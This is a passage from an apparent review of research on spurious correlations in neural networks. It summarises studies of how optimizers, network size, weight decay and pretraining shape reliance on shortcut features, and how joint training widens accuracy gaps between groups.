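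In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that the choice of optimizer can affect how simple a boundary a network with one hidden layer learns. In their data, one class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. Gradient descent aligns every hidden unit with the horizontal axis and produces a straight boundary. Sign-based descent, a simplified version of Adam, also aligns some units diagonally and produces a bent boundary, which makes fewer errors under suitable conditions.

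The proof by Vasudeva and colleagues uses a loss under which a sample keeps the same influence on training however confidently the network classifies it. Gradient starvation cannot occur under this loss, so the optimiser alone can create a preference for the simple rule. In experiments with ordinary losses, they found that Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks, including Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, though they don't claim that Adam is always better.

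In an experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, the better optimiser depended on the brightness of a single pixel. The pixel was added to each image of a handwritten digit at a position specific to that digit, so *r* = 1. When the pixel was faint, a convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent reached higher accuracy on digits without the pixel than one trained with Muon, but when it was bright, Muon did better. The two-weight calculation gives the same reversal, although Muon equalises directions in a weight matrix instead of individual weights. The comparison used the highest accuracy each network reached on digits without the pixel at any point in training, which someone with only the biased data could not have measured.

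Losing the preference for strong features can also hurt generalisation. In another experiment from the same paper, a linear network had to perform one simple task for seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but saw only some of the pairings in training. With gradient descent, the network learned the shared rule and got the unseen pairings right. With an idealised version of Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but did poorly on the unseen ones.

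### Depth and width

Experiments on network size seem to contradict each other. Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on data where the target predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with the shortcut's signal 64 times as large. Deeper networks relied more on the shortcut. But they used the same learning rate for every depth, so some of the difference might disappear if each depth used its own best rate.

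Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, also found that larger models had lower accuracy in the worst group, even when rare groups were given extra weight so that every group counted equally in the loss. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a ten-layer ResNet reached 74.4% accuracy in the worst group, while versions wide enough to fit every training image fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, where they varied the number of random features computed from a fixed pretrained network, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 features and at most 57.6% with enough features to fit every training image. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

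A small model cannot memorise the rare samples that contradict the bias, so it has to use the target to reduce its loss on them. A large model can follow the bias and memorise the exceptions, after which giving them extra weight has little effect because their loss is already close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size without the extra weight. For large models, discarding samples that match the bias worked much better than reweighting, because discarding them removes the advantage of a rule that fits only the majority.

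*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) reports that larger networks can rely less or more on the bias, depending on the task. They relied less on it in the WINDMILL data, where a complicated boundary separates the target classes perfectly. In the CIRCLES data, the classes can be made to overlap, so that no rule based on the target gets every sample right. Larger networks then relied more on the bias, especially when few training samples broke the correlation between the bias and the target.

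The same distinction applies to Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data, where *r* = 0.9. The target signal is so noisy that even the best rule based on it is right only 84% of the time.

| Data | Can the target alone fit every sample? | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified shortcut | no, 90% at best | more reliance on the bias |
| Noisy target with *r* = 0.9 | no, 84% at best | more reliance on the bias |
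| WINDMILL | yes, with a complex boundary | less reliance on the bias |
| Overlapping CIRCLES | no | more reliance on the bias when few samples break the correlation |

A likely explanation is that extra capacity helps a network both represent a complex target and memorise samples that the target cannot explain. Representing the target matters more in WINDMILL, while memorisation matters more in the noisy datasets. The photograph datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, fit this division less neatly. Most of their labels are correct, but a weak network may still be unable to recognise some birds.

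The balance of the data also matters. When Sagawa and colleagues set *r* to 0.5, larger models did better on the worst group. The learning rate can change which architecture does better. On Coloured MNIST, ResNet-50 did worse than a fully connected network when each used its worst learning rate, but better when each used its best.

### Penalties on large weights

In linear regression, weight decay makes a model rely more on the bias. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed the case where the label depends only on the target, plus noise. With enough samples and no weight decay, the model on average learns no dependence on the bias. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, and sharing weight between the target and the correlated bias makes that sum smaller while giving similar predictions.

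For two inputs of equal size, their formula gives the weights

$$w_c = \frac{1+\tau-\alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}$$

where τ is the effective strength of the penalty and α = 2*r* − 1. At *r* = 0.95, the weights are 1 and 0 without a penalty, but 0.73 and 0.23 with τ = 0.1. Doubling the size of the bias in the input raises its contribution from 0.23 to 0.28, so availability matters here too.

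Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on data from the same source as the training data lies in a range where the model uses the bias and a stronger penalty would make it use the bias more. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data therefore selects a model that relies somewhat on the bias. They extended the analysis to a nonlinear model with many random features, which behaves like linear regression with an additional penalty.

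A weight penalty can have the opposite effect in deep networks. In the learning-rate experiments on Coloured MNIST, adding a penalty on squared weights to a high learning rate raised the best accuracy from 92.2% to 94.3%. Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger penalties improved worst-group accuracy in large models trained with extra weight on rare groups. These models can memorise conflicting samples, and a penalty probably makes that harder. The regression model can't memorise this way because it has more samples than weights, so the penalty has no such benefit there.

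### Pretraining

In the compression account, a pretrained network already contains part of the description of a complex rule. If pretraining reduces the extra bits needed to describe the shape rule from 1,000 to 100, the switch in the earlier example comes after 2,000 samples instead of 20,000. Marty and colleagues propose this as a reason why pretraining helps, but they did not test it. Pretraining could also reduce the bits needed to describe a complex, unreliable cue, and the network would then avoid that cue over a smaller range of dataset sizes.

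Pretrained networks still respond to feature availability. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to images of birds on land and water. The classifier relied more on the bird when they enlarged it, hid parts of the background or added noise to the background. Pretraining helped overall, as it did in the Waterbirds experiments on last-layer retraining, but the background still influenced the classifier.

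Training settings still matter after pretraining. Researchers fine-tuned a small Swin Transformer, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, at different learning rates, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. The ranges were much wider for ResNets trained from scratch on coloured digits, but those experiments also used a different dataset and optimiser. One small image model is weak evidence about the much larger vision and language models now in use.

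### Unequal accuracy without a bias attribute

A preference for what is easy can also affect networks trained on data in which no other attribute predicts the label. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, study groups of equal size that differ only in how hard they are to classify. They measure the gap in test accuracy between the groups twice, first after training a separate network on each group and then after training one network on both. The *amplification factor* is the second gap divided by the first. If the gap is 10 points after separate training and 12 after joint training, the factor is 1.2.

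In one test, Bell and Sagun built two classes, each combining one category from an easy group (flowers and aquatic mammals) with one from a hard group (medium-sized mammals and carnivores), so knowing the group gave no information about the class. A ResNet-18 eventually classified all the training images correctly but remained less accurate on new images from the hard group. Across 30 such tasks, the ResNet-18's amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12. For LeNet, a small early convolutional network, it was 0.84 ± 0.04, perhaps because LeNet was inaccurate on both groups.

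Gradient starvation does not readily explain the lasting gap, because once a network has fitted the easy group, those samples have small errors and most of the training signal comes from the hard group. Some of the amplification may come from new mistakes that joint training makes possible. In the example, aquatic mammals belong to the opposite class from one of the two hard categories, so a jointly trained network can confuse animals that separately trained networks never have to tell apart.

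The factor fell to nearly 1 as ResNet-18 became wider, which fits the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger networks help when groups are balanced. It peaked at about 1.2 early in training, so stopping early could leave a larger gap. Weight decay had almost no effect, but penalizing how sharply the output responds to input changes brought the factor below 1.

Bell and Sagun found similar gaps when they trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces in the FairFace dataset, after equalising the number of images and the age distribution across race labels. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled black. Joint training produced a larger gap than separate training in all but one comparison with another group. For faces labelled white, joint training made the gaps smaller than expected. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects, joint training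 widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and the rest, although the mix of objects differed between income groups.

Balancing the groups had not been enough to close the accuracy gaps between them, so Bell and Sagun added about 60% more images of faces labelled black. This reduced that group's gap with every other group. Showing the network the existing images twice as often also helped, but less.
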